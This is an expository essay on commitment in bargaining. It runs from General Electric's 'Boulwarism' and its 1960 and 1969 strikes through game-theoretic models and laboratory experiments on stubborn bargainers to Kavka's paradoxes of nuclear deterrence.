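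The exception for new facts let GE correct its mistakes without seeming to yield to pressure. It also left a loophole, since either side could present a concession as a response to new information. But GE held most of the information. When union negotiators asked in 1960 what various benefits would cost, the company's negotiators said they talked about the "level of benefits", not costs. Philip Moore, GE's chief negotiator, answered "somewhere between zero and 100 per cent" when the union asked how many employees a proposed income scheme would have helped in the previous two years.

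### What bound the company

GE's publicity put its reputation with its workforce at stake. In September and October 1960, a typical employee at some of the larger plants received more than 100 written messages from the company. Once GE had told its employees that its offer was final, it could not raise the offer without looking dishonest or weak.

GE's policy of equal terms made concessions expensive as well as embarrassing. GE made substantially the same offer to every union, and it assured employees without a union that they would gain nothing by joining one. In 1960 it had about 250,000 employees, of whom 120,000 belonged to bargaining units. The International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers (IUE) represented 70,000 of these, and about 100 other unions and bargaining agents represented the rest. Giving the IUE's 70,000 a raise therefore meant giving the other 50,000 one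 too, which multiplied the cost by about 1.7 before counting unrepresented employees. That year GE also gave the unrepresented employees its proposed raise before the IUE had agreed to anything.

These constraints held GE to particular terms, not just a total cost. Four days before the 1960 strike, a union negotiator suggested that locals could divert some of the money GE had set aside for wages and income support into extra unemployment pay. He said this would not raise the company's costs. Moore replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". GE also opposed that kind of benefit on principle, so it might have refused anyway. But if GE refused because it would look ridiculous, the commitment kept workers from getting a change they wanted without saving the company any money.

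A union can bind itself in similar ways. Schelling observed that union officials often stir up their members before wage talks, perhaps even persuading them that a negotiator who fails to get close to $2 an hour must be incompetent. The officials then can't accept $1.60 without losing control of the members or their own jobs, and management faces a strike that the union's leaders can't prevent. The IUE tried some publicity, including a caravan that travelled from city to city, but the company's campaign was far larger. The union also depended on the people GE was addressing. In 1958 it had reopened talks on job security but won neither concessions nor enough support for a strike. GE's messages therefore strengthened the company's commitment and weakened the union's.

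### The 1960 strike and the court's ruling

GE offered a raise of 3 per cent, a later one of 4 per cent, and various benefits. The IUE struck on 2 October 1960. Its Schenectady local joined only on 6 October, after GE had offered the local better interim terms than it had offered the national negotiators. By 22 October the union had capitulated, signing a short memorandum before it had seen the full contract. Once the union was close to surrendering, GE felt free to grant a retraining request it had previously refused.

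American law requires employers to bargain with unions in good faith, but not to make concessions. In December 1964 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that GE had not bargained in good faith, and in October 1969 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the ruling by two votes to one. All three judges agreed that GE had broken the law by withholding cost information and by bypassing the national union to deal with its locals, but they disagreed about whether GE's overall approach to bargaining was also unlawful.

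Kaufman held that an employer may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about its firmness that it can no longer change its position. He wrote that GE was "trapped by its own creation". He saw no difference between an employer who goes on a long holiday after ordering his negotiator not to budge and one who stays and repeats the order every day, so a company could not excuse its stubbornness by arranging to have no choice. The ruling still allowed employers to open with their best offer, stand by it and write to their employees. Judge Sterry Waterman, who agreed with Kaufman, considered the offence to be advertising firmness as a policy, because a company's pride and reputation for truthfulness then keep it from changing its mind.

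Judge Henry Friendly, dissenting, doubted that GE was locked into its offer. It had offered to reopen wage talks in 1962 in place of the automatic 4 per cent raise, to exchange a quarter of that raise for more time off, and to relax an unpopular exclusion in its insurance plan. The majority thought these changes minor. Both views may be right, since GE could adjust details and still be unable to raise its wage offer under pressure. Friendly also pointed out that a union binds itself in the same way if it wins a good contract from one employer and announces that it will take no less from the others, which nobody had thought illegal.

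The case established little about whether Boulwarism kept wages down. The union accepted essentially GE's package, though its negotiators had called the wage offer inadequate. But Friendly noted that nobody in the case had challenged the offer's fairness, and the court did not have to decide what the workers would have got by haggling. Finding out would require comparing their pay with that of similar workers whose employers did haggle.

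### The unions combine

Equal terms helped GE as long as it could settle with its unions one at a time. According to VanHofwegen's *General Electric Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, a summary of a separate court case, by 1966 GE dealt with more than 80 unions, and the IUE had formed a joint bargaining committee with seven others. Time's *Labor* describes talks apparently from that year. Sixty hours before 125,000 workers were due to strike, GE raised its offer very slightly. The union leaders accepted, although the raise fell far short of their demands, because they feared an injunction that would have stopped the strike for 80 days. In June 1969 the Second Circuit decided the case VanHofwegen summarizes, and by Friendly's account the decision significantly strengthened the IUE's bargaining position.

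That autumn, a GE spokesman objected to newspapers calling the company's new proposal its "first" offer, since this implied there would be a second. Asked whether it was final, he said, "Not necessarily". The unions struck on 27 October, the day before the court ruled on the events of 1960. *The History of the CBC*, by the United Electrical Workers (UE), GE's main union until 1950, says that more than 150,000 workers took part and that they defeated Boulwarism after 102 days. UE's president called the result the first negotiated settlement with GE in 20 years.

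The terms are less clear-cut. *General Electric Strike (IUE-CWA)*, a history page hosted by the University of Massachusetts Boston, lists a general raise of 50 cents, the return of cost-of-living adjustments with a cap, sick and personal days for hourly workers, and a five-week vacation. But *GE Has a Better Idea* (1970), a report by the radical news agency Liberation News Service that the newspaper Fifth Estate also printed, put the first-year raise at 20 cents, the same as GE's offer before the strike. If both figures are right, the other 30 cents came in later years, for which GE had proposed only annual talks about wages. On that reading, GE held to its offer on immediate pay and gave way on almost everything after it, while the workers went more than three months without wages. The report also quoted the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that both sides had enough concessions to claim victory.

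### When both sides demand nearly everything

In 1960 GE's commitment held and the union's failed, but in 1969 both held for months. Game theorists usually start analyzing such contests from a game that John Nash published in 1953. Two parties dividing a surplus of 1 each demand a share at the same time. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

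Any two demands that add up to 1 form a Nash equilibrium of this demand game, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. Two demands for the whole surplus are also an equilibrium, because a party facing such a demand gets nothing whatever it asks for. Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Asking for a little more then adds a small risk of getting nothing, and a party that expects 0.9 has nine times as much to lose as one that expects 0.1. The party with the larger demand therefore has more reason to lower it, and if both care only about money, their incentives balance at an equal split. In general, they balance at the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement.

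Schelling worried about a different uncertainty, whether a commitment will hold. Suppose that GE and a union can each try to commit to demanding nearly the whole surplus, and that each commitment holds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one holds, the other party accepts the demand. If neither holds, they split the surplus equally.

When both try, a party gets nearly 1 with probability *q*(1 − *q*), because its own attempt must hold and the other's fail. It gets one half with probability (1 − *q*)², when both attempts fail, and otherwise nothing. Its expected share is *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2, which simplifies to (1 − *q*²)/2. If it waits while the other tries, it gets one half only when the other's attempt fails, so it expects (1 − *q*)/2. With *q* at one half, the expected shares are as follows, with GE's first:

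| | Union tries | Union waits |
|---|---|---|
| **GE tries** | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| **GE waits** | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each party does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. A quarter of the time, both attempts hold and they reach no agreement. Each party's expected payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had waited.

In this example, a law that prevented both sides from binding themselves would raise each party's expected share from 0.375 to 0.5. A law that restrained only GE would reduce its share to 0.25 and raise the union's to 0.75. Judge Friendly objected that the majority's reasoning would restrict unions as well as employers, but here both sides gain only if the rule restricts both.

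### Why deadlock can be hard to avoid

Vincent Crawford (1982) gave Schelling's argument its first full mathematical form. In his model, the parties make their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and both then decide simultaneously whether to do so. A party may sensibly make an aggressive demand in the hope that it will have a lot to lose by backing down and the other party will have little. Sometimes both have a lot to lose, so neither backs down and they miss a deal that both knew to be worthwhile. The example above is a simplified version in which a party would lose either nothing by backing down or too much to consider it.

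Crawford's model has more than one equilibrium, and so does the example. If attempts to commit are free and hold more than half the time, both parties could try to bind themselves to half, since trying for everything would be too risky against an opponent who is likely to be bound. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) showed that a small cost of attempting commitment removes such equilibria. Suppose the union has tried to bind itself to half. GE will get half by waiting, whether or not the union's attempt holds, so it waits and saves the cost. But if GE is waiting, the union does better to try for everything, and then GE does better to try too.

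Ellingsen and Miettinen found that when attempts to commit sometimes fail and cost little enough, the only reasonable outcome is that both sides try to commit to getting nearly everything and deadlock with probability *q*², where *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the example, an attempt must cost less than *q*(1 − *q*)/2, which is what a party gains by trying when the other side also tries. This limit is 0.125 when *q* is one half. More reliable commitments make the result worse. If attempts succeed nine times in ten and cost almost nothing, bargaining fails 81 per cent of the time and each side expects less than a tenth of the surplus.

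If commitments never fail, a party that is sure the other will attempt one has no reason to pay for its own attempt. One side can then take everything while the other waits, but the model does not determine which side. Both sides may also randomise. If an attempt costs 5 per cent of the surplus, each party tries 90 per cent of the time. Trying wins the whole surplus when the other side waits, which happens one time in ten, so it earns 10 per cent of the surplus on average, or 5 per cent after the cost. Waiting also earns 5 per cent on average, because it yields half the surplus one time in ten. Both sides try 81 per cent of the time, so bargaining again fails that often, and together they expect to receive a tenth of the surplus.

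*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* finds that the 2008 result depends on the parties being able to attempt commitment only before the negotiations, and on those attempts being uncertain to succeed. Real negotiators can often bind themselves again during the talks, and their commitments can wear off. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) analysed commitments that lapse at random, after which a party can make a new one. The parties still begin with incompatible offers but reach agreement when one party's commitment lapses, so the waste is delay. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. This is closer to what happened at GE, where strikes ended after three weeks in 1960 and 102 days in 1970, though the two-party model leaves out the members whose support the union had to keep.

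### When commitments lead to compromise

Deadlock is much less likely if both parties know exactly how much each would lose by backing down. Each can then work out which demands the other would abandon, so neither has to gamble. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) summarise the results of several such models in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. In these models, the parties reach an efficient agreement, and commitments typically affect only how they divide the surplus.

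Commitments that rarely hold can also lead to compromise. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who assured the public in May 2015 that his government would not back down on pensions or labour law. In July he signed an agreement that crossed almost all of his red lines, in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package. Few observers had expected him to keep to them, which raises the question of why he drew them.

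In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and try to commit to it, but each attempt succeeds with only a small probability ε. Neither can tell whether the other is bound. A party whose attempt fails can compromise or insist on its own proposal as though it were bound. If both compromise, they settle at a point between their proposals, so a more ambitious proposal gets better terms for the party making it. If both insist, there is no deal.

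Suppose each party has a 0.1 chance of being bound to its demand (ε = 0.1), the surplus is 1, and two free parties who compromise meet halfway. Each party asks for 0.55 and offers the other 0.45. If a free party insists and expects a free opponent to compromise, it gets 0.55 unless the opponent is bound, for an average of 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. If it compromises, it gets 0.45 from a bound opponent and 0.5 from a free one, for an average of 0.045 + 0.45 = 0.495. If the demands were any further apart, it would rather insist. Both parties therefore keep their demands modest so that a free opponent will compromise. As ε approaches zero, the demands converge and the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which here is an equal split.

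In the 2008 model, by contrast, a party whose attempt has failed cannot pretend that it succeeded, and if both attempts fail, the parties get a fixed division regardless of their first demands. A party whose attempt fails therefore loses nothing by having made an extreme demand. This difference matters as much as the strength of the commitments. When *q* is 0.1, parties in the earlier example still demand nearly everything, although they deadlock only 1 per cent of the time.

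Weak commitments can nevertheless have a large effect on who gets what. If one party's attempts to commit are three times as likely to hold as the other's, and they still meet halfway when both compromise, that party's share approaches three quarters as both probabilities shrink towards zero. Skill at haggling also matters, because it determines where between the two proposals the parties settle. Tatur cites the German metalworkers' union IG Metall, which demanded a 5.5 per cent raise in 2015 against an employers' offer of 2.2 per cent and settled for 3.4, a little over a third of the way up. GE considered such haggling pointless, but in the model each side's opening position moves the compromise, so a party that opened with the terms it expected to get would end up with worse ones.

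The number of parties and the rule for reaching agreement also affect whether commitments make bargaining inefficient. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare before each round of voting that they will reject anything below a chosen share, and the declarations bind with a given probability. If agreement must be unanimous, some equilibrium always wastes part of the surplus, and efficient equilibria exist only when commitments are reliable enough and the players few enough. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A plausible reason is that a majority can leave out a member who has committed to an excessive demand, whereas under unanimity every member can block the deal. The IUE's constitution let its national board conclude agreements without individual locals' consent. In 1970 strikers in Schenectady, Syracuse and several other places voted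 against the settlement, but the strike still ended.

### What people commit to

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment in a variant of the ultimatum game with 12 euros to divide, where the proposer keeps 2 euros if there is no agreement. In one version the responder could first bind herself, visibly and irrevocably, to a minimum share. If both players care only about money, she should demand and get 10 euros, since the proposer would get no more than 2 by refusing. In another version both players could bind themselves at the same time. The proposer gains nothing by binding himself, because he can wait to see her demand and then keep whatever is left.

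Responders who could commit asked for about half, less than proposers demanded in the ordinary ultimatum game. When both could commit, proposers still did so, and both sides' demands clustered even more closely around half. In the later rounds, almost every pair reached agreement in both versions with commitment, while players of the ordinary game kept losing money to rejected offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are reciprocity and a concern that both players have equal opportunities.

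These commitments were free and never failed, so the experiment didn't recreate the conditions under which Ellingsen and Miettinen had predicted deadlock in 2008. When commitments are free and certain, it is an equilibrium for both players to demand half, and an equal split is an easy choice when neither has earned the money. GE and its unions had no such obvious figure to agree on. In another experiment, by Chen and colleagues (2024), responders chose a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the minimum credible, but many responders set the penalty too low. Responders also committed in much the same way whether or not they would learn of the proposer's commitment first, which suggests that the risk of deadlock hardly restrained them.

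## Laboratory bargaining against stubborn opponents

Chlaß and Miettinen gave their experimental subjects a way to bind themselves. Most bargainers have none, but they can still gain by acting like someone who never yields, provided the other side believes that such people exist. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives the example of a seller who asks $10,000 for a carpet that he values at $2,000. The buyer would pay up to $12,000 but offers $4,000. Some buyers and sellers never move from their first price, and neither man can tell whether he is facing one of them. The buyer gains $2,000 if he gives in, but $8,000 if the seller gives in first. A buyer who would willingly pay $10,000 therefore has a reason to keep offering $4,000, and the seller has the same reason to keep asking $10,000.

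The example comes from the model that Abreu and Gul developed in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). In the model, a stubborn player always demands the same share, accepts any offer of at least that much and rejects everything else. A flexible player wants as much as possible as soon as possible and may pretend to be stubborn.

### The chain-store paradox

The idea grew out of a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A rival who stays out gets 1, and the chain gets 5 from that town. If he enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them nothing. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. The rival in the 19th town can foresee this, so fighting him would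 deter nobody either. The same argument works back to the first town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten could find no fault in this logic. Yet it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the others, and Selten said that in the chain's place he would fight.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, proposed a solution to the chain-store paradox. They allowed a small chance that the chain always fights rivals who enter its markets. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because sharing a market even once would show all later rivals that it is ordinary.

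Even a very small chance that the chain always fights can keep rivals out. With Selten's payoffs, a rival gains 1 by entering if the chain shares and loses 1 if it fights, so he stays out if he thinks a fight more likely than not. In the last town, only a chain that always fights would fight, so the probability that the chain is of this kind must exceed one half to keep him out. In the town before, one quarter is enough, because an ordinary chain will sometimes fight there to pass for one that always fights. The threshold halves with each earlier town and is 1/128 when seven towns are left. If the rivals start out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain always fights, none of them enters any of the first 14 towns.

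Roger Myerson brought this reasoning to bargaining in 1991. If one party is certainly flexible, the other may be stubborn, and they can exchange offers quickly, the flexible party accepts the stubborn demand almost immediately, however unlikely it is that the other is stubborn. This makes small concessions dangerous. If the carpet seller drops his price to $7,000, he reveals that he is flexible, and the buyer can hold out for $4,000. Abreu and Gul extended the analysis to bargains where either side may be stubborn, and showed that at any moment a flexible player can, in effect, only insist on the original demand or accept the other player's.

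### The cost of holding out

In game theory, a war of attrition is a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. Suppose two players are dividing a surplus of 1. Player 1 demands a share *a*₁ and player 2 demands *a*₂, and the demands add up to more than 1. Player 2 gets the remaining 1 − *a*₁ if she concedes and *a*₂ if player 1 concedes.

Neither can plan to concede at a predictable moment. If player 1 were sure to give in on Friday, player 2 would never give in on Thursday, and he would do better not to wait until Friday. In equilibrium, each player instead concedes at random, at a steady rate that makes the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. For player 2, waiting delays a share of 1 − *a*₁, which costs her *r*₂(1 − *a*₁) per week if *r*₂ is the weekly rate at which she discounts the future. But player 1 may concede in the meantime, and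 she would then be better off by *a*₂ − (1 − *a*₁), or *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. If he concedes at a rate λ₁, this prospect is worth λ₁(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1) per week. The cost and the benefit are equal when

λ₁ = *r*₂(1 − *a*₁) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1).

Player 1's rate of concession has to be just high enough to keep player 2 waiting, so it depends on player 2's impatience. The formula for player 2 is the same with the player numbers swapped.

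Suppose both players demand 0.6 of the surplus and discount at 0.1 a week, so that a week's delay reduces the value of their eventual share by about a tenth. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2, or roughly a one in five chance each week. On average, it takes about two and a half weeks for one of them to give in. A flexible player who is indifferent between conceding now and later can expect only the 0.4 that conceding now would bring. Two flexible players together expect 0.8, so a fifth of the surplus is lost to delay.

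Both players would do better to split the surplus equally at the start, and neither gets more by pretending to be stubborn than by conceding immediately. But if one always conceded immediately, the other would take 0.6 of the surplus. When the players are alike and each demands *a*, two flexible players lose 2*a* − 1 of the surplus to delay, so larger demands waste more. The carpet buyer and seller each demand $8,000 of a $10,000 surplus, so if they are equally patient and equally likely to be stubborn, each expects $2,000 and they lose the other $6,000.

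*Conditional Recall* suggests that someone who could forget what the other side had done would be harder to coerce, because the other side could not build a threatening reputation with them.

### Who gives way at the start

Since only flexible players concede, a player seems more likely to be stubborn the longer they hold out. If each player has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn at first, and both demand 0.6, the chance rises to 14 per cent after five weeks without a concession and 37 per cent after ten. It reaches 100 per cent after 15 weeks, because every flexible player would have conceded by then. If both players are stubborn, which happens once in 400 bargains, they never agree.

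In equilibrium, both players must reach this point at the same moment. Suppose that after eight weeks player 2 would be certain that player 1 was stubborn, while she herself might still be flexible. A flexible player 2 would then give in immediately, since she would gain nothing by waiting. But a flexible player 1 would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly before the eight weeks were up, so player 2 could not become certain that he was stubborn.

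If *z* is the initial chance that a player is stubborn, and he doesn't concede at the start, his opponent becomes certain that he is stubborn after −log(*z*)/λ weeks, where log is the natural logarithm. Abreu and Gul treat this time as a measure of weakness. The player with the longer time has to concede at the start with some probability. If she then doesn't concede, the other player has more reason to think that she is stubborn, which shortens her time to match his. The table gives examples in which both players demand 0.6. Except where noted, each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn and discounts at 0.1 a week.

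| | Player 1's time to certainty | Player 2's time to certainty | Chance that player 2 gives way at once | Flexible player 1 expects | Flexible player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players alike | 15 weeks | 15 weeks | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 discounts at 0.2 | 7.5 weeks | 15 weeks | 78% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Player 1 has a 10% chance of being stubborn | 11.5 weeks | 15 weeks | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

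Impatience weakens player 2's position indirectly. The more impatient she is, the faster player 1 has to concede to keep her waiting, so if he hasn't conceded after a few weeks, that is stronger evidence that he never will. Her expected share stays at 0.40 in every row because she is always willing to concede at once. Player 1 gets the whole benefit of her weakness, and less of the surplus is wasted.

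Patience matters more than the initial chance of being stubborn, which affects the time to certainty only through its logarithm. Doubling player 2's discount rate helps player 1 as much as raising player 1's chance of being stubborn from 5 per cent to 22 per cent.

A player can also become stronger by asking for less. Suppose that some stubborn people demand 0.55, and that player 1 imitates them while player 2 still demands 0.6. If each again has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn after making those demands, player 2 gives way at once 28 per cent of the time, and player 1 expects 0.44 instead of the 0.40 he would get by demanding 0.6. If the chance is only one in 10,000, she gives way at once 64 per cent of the time and he expects about 0.50. So when stubborn people are very rare, the player who makes the slightly more modest demand usually gets it. Abreu and Gul prove that if stubborn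 people are rare enough, and there are enough kinds of stubborn demand to imitate, delay disappears and the players' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, so a player who discounts half as fast as the other gets two thirds.

Levin (2006) explains, in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, that the results of earlier bargaining models depended heavily on who made the offers and how much time passed between them. In Abreu and Gul's model, these details stop mattering once both players can make offers often, although who states a demand first can still matter.

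The result is less robust to changes in the assumptions about stubborn people. Abreu and Gul assume that each of them is given a fixed demand, but *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2025) lets them choose their initial demand. When stubborn people are rare, the model then makes almost no predictions, since every feasible payoff can occur in some equilibrium. When they are common, the players either agree immediately or face long delays. This is a serious limitation, because someone who refuses to back down may well have thought beforehand about what to ask for.

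### Computers that never back down

The theory is hard to test on ordinary bargains because nobody can observe how stubborn each party thinks the other might be. In a laboratory, experimenters can program some players never to yield and tell the other players about them.

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, based their experiment directly on Abreu and Gul's model. Two players named their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, the players entered a war of attrition, in which they repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. In some treatments, computers played as stubborn opponents, while in others all the players were people. Some versions let people choose from only a few demands. Players bargained over lottery chances rather than sums of money, which was meant to remove the effect of their attitudes to risk.

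People imitated the computers, as the theory predicts. They demanded more than half substantially more often when they had computers to imitate, and limiting the choice of demands made this still more common. Some people instead claimed only a third at the start, which avoids a conflict with anyone who demands two thirds or less. Embrey and colleagues interpreted this as a preference for avoiding conflict.

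The theory's numerical predictions were less accurate. People made aggressive demands more often than predicted, and their conflicts lasted longer. These two errors may be connected, because players who demand more concede more slowly in the model. If both players in the earlier example demanded 0.7 instead of 0.6, each would concede at a rate of 0.075 rather than 0.2, and the average wait would rise from two and a half weeks to almost seven.

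*Reputational Spillovers* (2026) takes the excess as a sign that the effective amount of stubbornness in the laboratory was far from negligible. Much of the theory concerns the case where this amount is close to zero, and predicts that delay disappears there. If the chance of meeting a stubborn opponent is usually substantial, that prediction, the most reassuring result in the theory, tells us little about actual bargaining.

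### When people can walk away

In most real negotiations, either side can leave and do something else. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel argued in 2002 that this should discourage people from pretending to be stubborn. Suppose a stubborn player demands 70 per cent of the total, but each player can end the talks and take a third. A flexible opponent would rather leave than accept 30 per cent, so pretending to be stubborn can't win the 70 per cent. Flexible players therefore don't make that demand, and anyone who hears it can conclude that the other player really is stubborn and leave at once.

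Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested how students in Oslo and Copenhagen bargained when an opponent might be stubborn. The players took turns to make offers, and the sum shrank by 10 per cent after each round. If everyone were selfish and there were no chance of a stubborn opponent, the first proposer would get 53 per cent. In half of the four main treatments, players knew that there was a 25 per cent chance of facing a computer that always demanded 70 per cent. In half, either player could leave, which gave each of them a third of what remained. All the treatments had a button for demanding 70 per cent, so that the figure was equally prominent in each. The analysis left out the first three games to allow for learning.

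| | Opening demands above two thirds | Average delay between people |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, no exit | about 45% | 1.6 rounds |
| Computers, exit | 13% | 0.3 rounds |
| No computers, no exit | 11% | about 1 round |
| No computers, exit | 10% | about 0.3 rounds |

Where people could leave, opponents almost always did so when faced with a demand above two thirds, so such a demand was a mistake for a flexible player. Heggedal and colleagues therefore estimate that 10 to 13 per cent of participants were stubborn by nature. Subtracting that share from the 45 per cent suggests that about a third of participants in the first treatment were imitating the computers.

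Being able to leave reduced both imitation and delay, but it didn't make the players significantly better off as a group. In the treatment with computers, players who could leave lost 11 per cent of the available money on average, compared with 2 per cent in games that ended in agreement. Each exit destroyed a third of the money, and people often left when staying would have paid them more. The average demand that made a responder leave immediately was 65 per cent with computers and 61 per cent without. Accepting those demands would have given the responder 35 or 39 per cent, rather than the third they got by leaving.

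A dislike of getting less than the other player can explain these exits, as it may explain rejections in the ultimatum game. Leaving gives both players the same amount, while accepting 39 per cent leaves the responder 22 percentage points behind the proposer. Someone who would give up about a quarter of a euro to avoid being a euro behind would prefer to leave. Some responders may also have wanted to punish the proposer. In either case, Compte and Jehiel's argument correctly predicted that exits would discourage imitation, but not how often people would use them.

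### Imitation needs someone to imitate

The results without computers are more puzzling. About a tenth of the participants seem to have been stubborn by nature, so flexible players could have gained by imitating them. Yet demands above two thirds were about as rare when nobody could leave as when players could. Heggedal and colleagues suspect that people imitate stubbornness only when they share a belief about what a stubborn person demands. With the computers, 70 per cent was the obvious demand to imitate, but without them one player might expect stubborn people to hold out for 60 per cent and another might expect 80.

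To explore this, Heggedal and colleagues ran more treatments in which the only possible demands were 50 and 70 per cent. Without computers, demands for 70 per cent rose by 15 percentage points, but the increase was significant in only one of two statistical tests. With computers, the restriction made little difference. Telling players after each game whether they had faced a computer or a person also made little difference, so people were probably not using the computers mainly as cover for demands they would otherwise have been embarrassed to make. Heggedal and colleagues did not measure beliefs directly, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

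It does fit the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, in which responders could commit themselves fully at no cost but asked for only about half. These responders had more power than anyone in Heggedal and colleagues' experiment, but they had faced no stubborn opponent whose higher demand they could copy. The comparison is weak evidence because the games differ in many other ways.

The stubborn tenth may not have been stubborn in Abreu and Gul's sense. Heggedal and colleagues looked at games without computers or exits in which someone opened by demanding more than two thirds. Of the people who did this and got another turn to make an offer, only half demanded more than two thirds again. The others may have been confused, or trying their luck. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi showed in a 2003 theoretical paper that evolution need not eliminate truly stubborn people, despite the money they lose, if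 flexible behaviour has even a tiny disadvantage, such as the effort of working out what to do.

People also differ in how readily they imitate stubborn players. In Malik, Mihm and colleagues' *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, another experiment based on Abreu and Gul's model, men were more likely than women to do so when nobody knew the other player's gender. The difference disappeared when players knew each other's gender. In the model, two people with the same patience and reputation should behave alike, so something else must have influenced their choices.

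Delay in ordinary negotiations may not come from imitating stubborn bargainers. Earlier experiments found that each side tends to see whatever favours it as fair, which can produce an impasse without anyone pretending. Two sides may also delay because their patience changes differently over time, even if they know everything about each other. *Reputational Spillovers* cites field evidence from 2020 that only about a third of bargaining exchanges ended in immediate agreement and that many ended with no agreement, but this doesn't distinguish between the explanations, since all of them predict such delays.

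Most of the laboratory games also matched strangers who bargained once and then changed partners, whereas General Electric had many unions watching how it treated each one. Schelling counted such an audience as an advantage, but *Reputational Spillovers* describes conditions under which it does harm. One player negotiates with several others at once, and they all learn from how that player treats each of them. The harm plausibly arises because conceding to one opponent reveals flexibility to all, so the player holds out longer in every negotiation than any single one would justify.

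## Nuclear threats

A responder who rejects a $2 offer loses $2 and may get better offers later, but a government that answers a nuclear attack in kind may kill millions of people and protect nobody, because the attack it wanted to prevent has already happened. The government has strong reason to commit to retaliation before an attack, even though it may have no reason to retaliate afterwards. Reputation gave General Electric a reason not to back down, but it is little help here because a destroyed country has no later bargains to protect.

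### The paradoxes of deterrence

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) asks whether it could be right to threaten nuclear retaliation. It imagines a nation, N, that can prevent a nuclear attack by its rival only by making this threat. The rival would probably discover a bluff, so N must intend to retaliate. But if the rival destroyed N in a surprise attack, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race.

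Suppose, for illustration, that an attack by either side would kill 100 million people, and that the rival has a 50 per cent chance of attacking if N doesn't intend to retaliate and a 1 per cent chance if N does. The expected number of deaths is 50 million if N doesn't intend to retaliate. If N does, there is a 1 per cent chance that both sides attack and 200 million people die, so the expected number is 2 million. Forming the intention therefore reduces expected deaths by 48 million, but acting on it would kill another 100 million people and save no one.

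Kavka assumed that when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided that this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He added the proviso so that people who think some acts are always wrong could accept the assumption too. Three paradoxes follow from it:

1. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
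2. A rational and morally good person cannot form that intention, because they know that they would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. A vengeful person can, so virtue can prevent someone from doing the right thing.
3. A good person in this position ought to try to become worse, for example by going through a re-education programme that would make them value revenge above innocent lives.

The first paradox contradicts a principle most moral philosophers had taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had used this principle to condemn nuclear deterrence. Kavka replied that the principle holds for ordinary intentions because their only important effects come from the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects other people's behavior, and if it succeeds, the intended act never takes place.

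One objection to the third paradox is that bluffing would be easier than corrupting oneself. Kavka answered that a government could do both, bluffing while it tried to acquire the real intention. If the disaster is bad enough, even a small improvement in the chance of preventing it is worth a great deal. In another version of the paradox, people are already vengeful enough to retaliate, and it may be wrong for them to reform.

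Kavka admitted that bluffing usually has a good chance of working, so few real situations would meet all his conditions. But several writers on strategy had claimed that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate. If they were right, the paradoxes might apply to the superpowers.

### Can it be rational to retaliate?

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. On the reconstruction in *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991), a rational agent should adopt the dispositions that best serve its aims and then act on them. If an agent would reconsider everything after an attack, others would know in advance that it was harmless. Since nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, and the intention to retaliate is rational, retaliation is rational too.

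Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with almost everything in Gauthier's paper except this step. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, so we can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction, even though the first may cause the second. He took the same view of the people who would launch the missiles. If deterrence really required them to intend useless slaughter, they would be both benefactors of their country and evil beyond imagining, and he saw no need for a single verdict on them.

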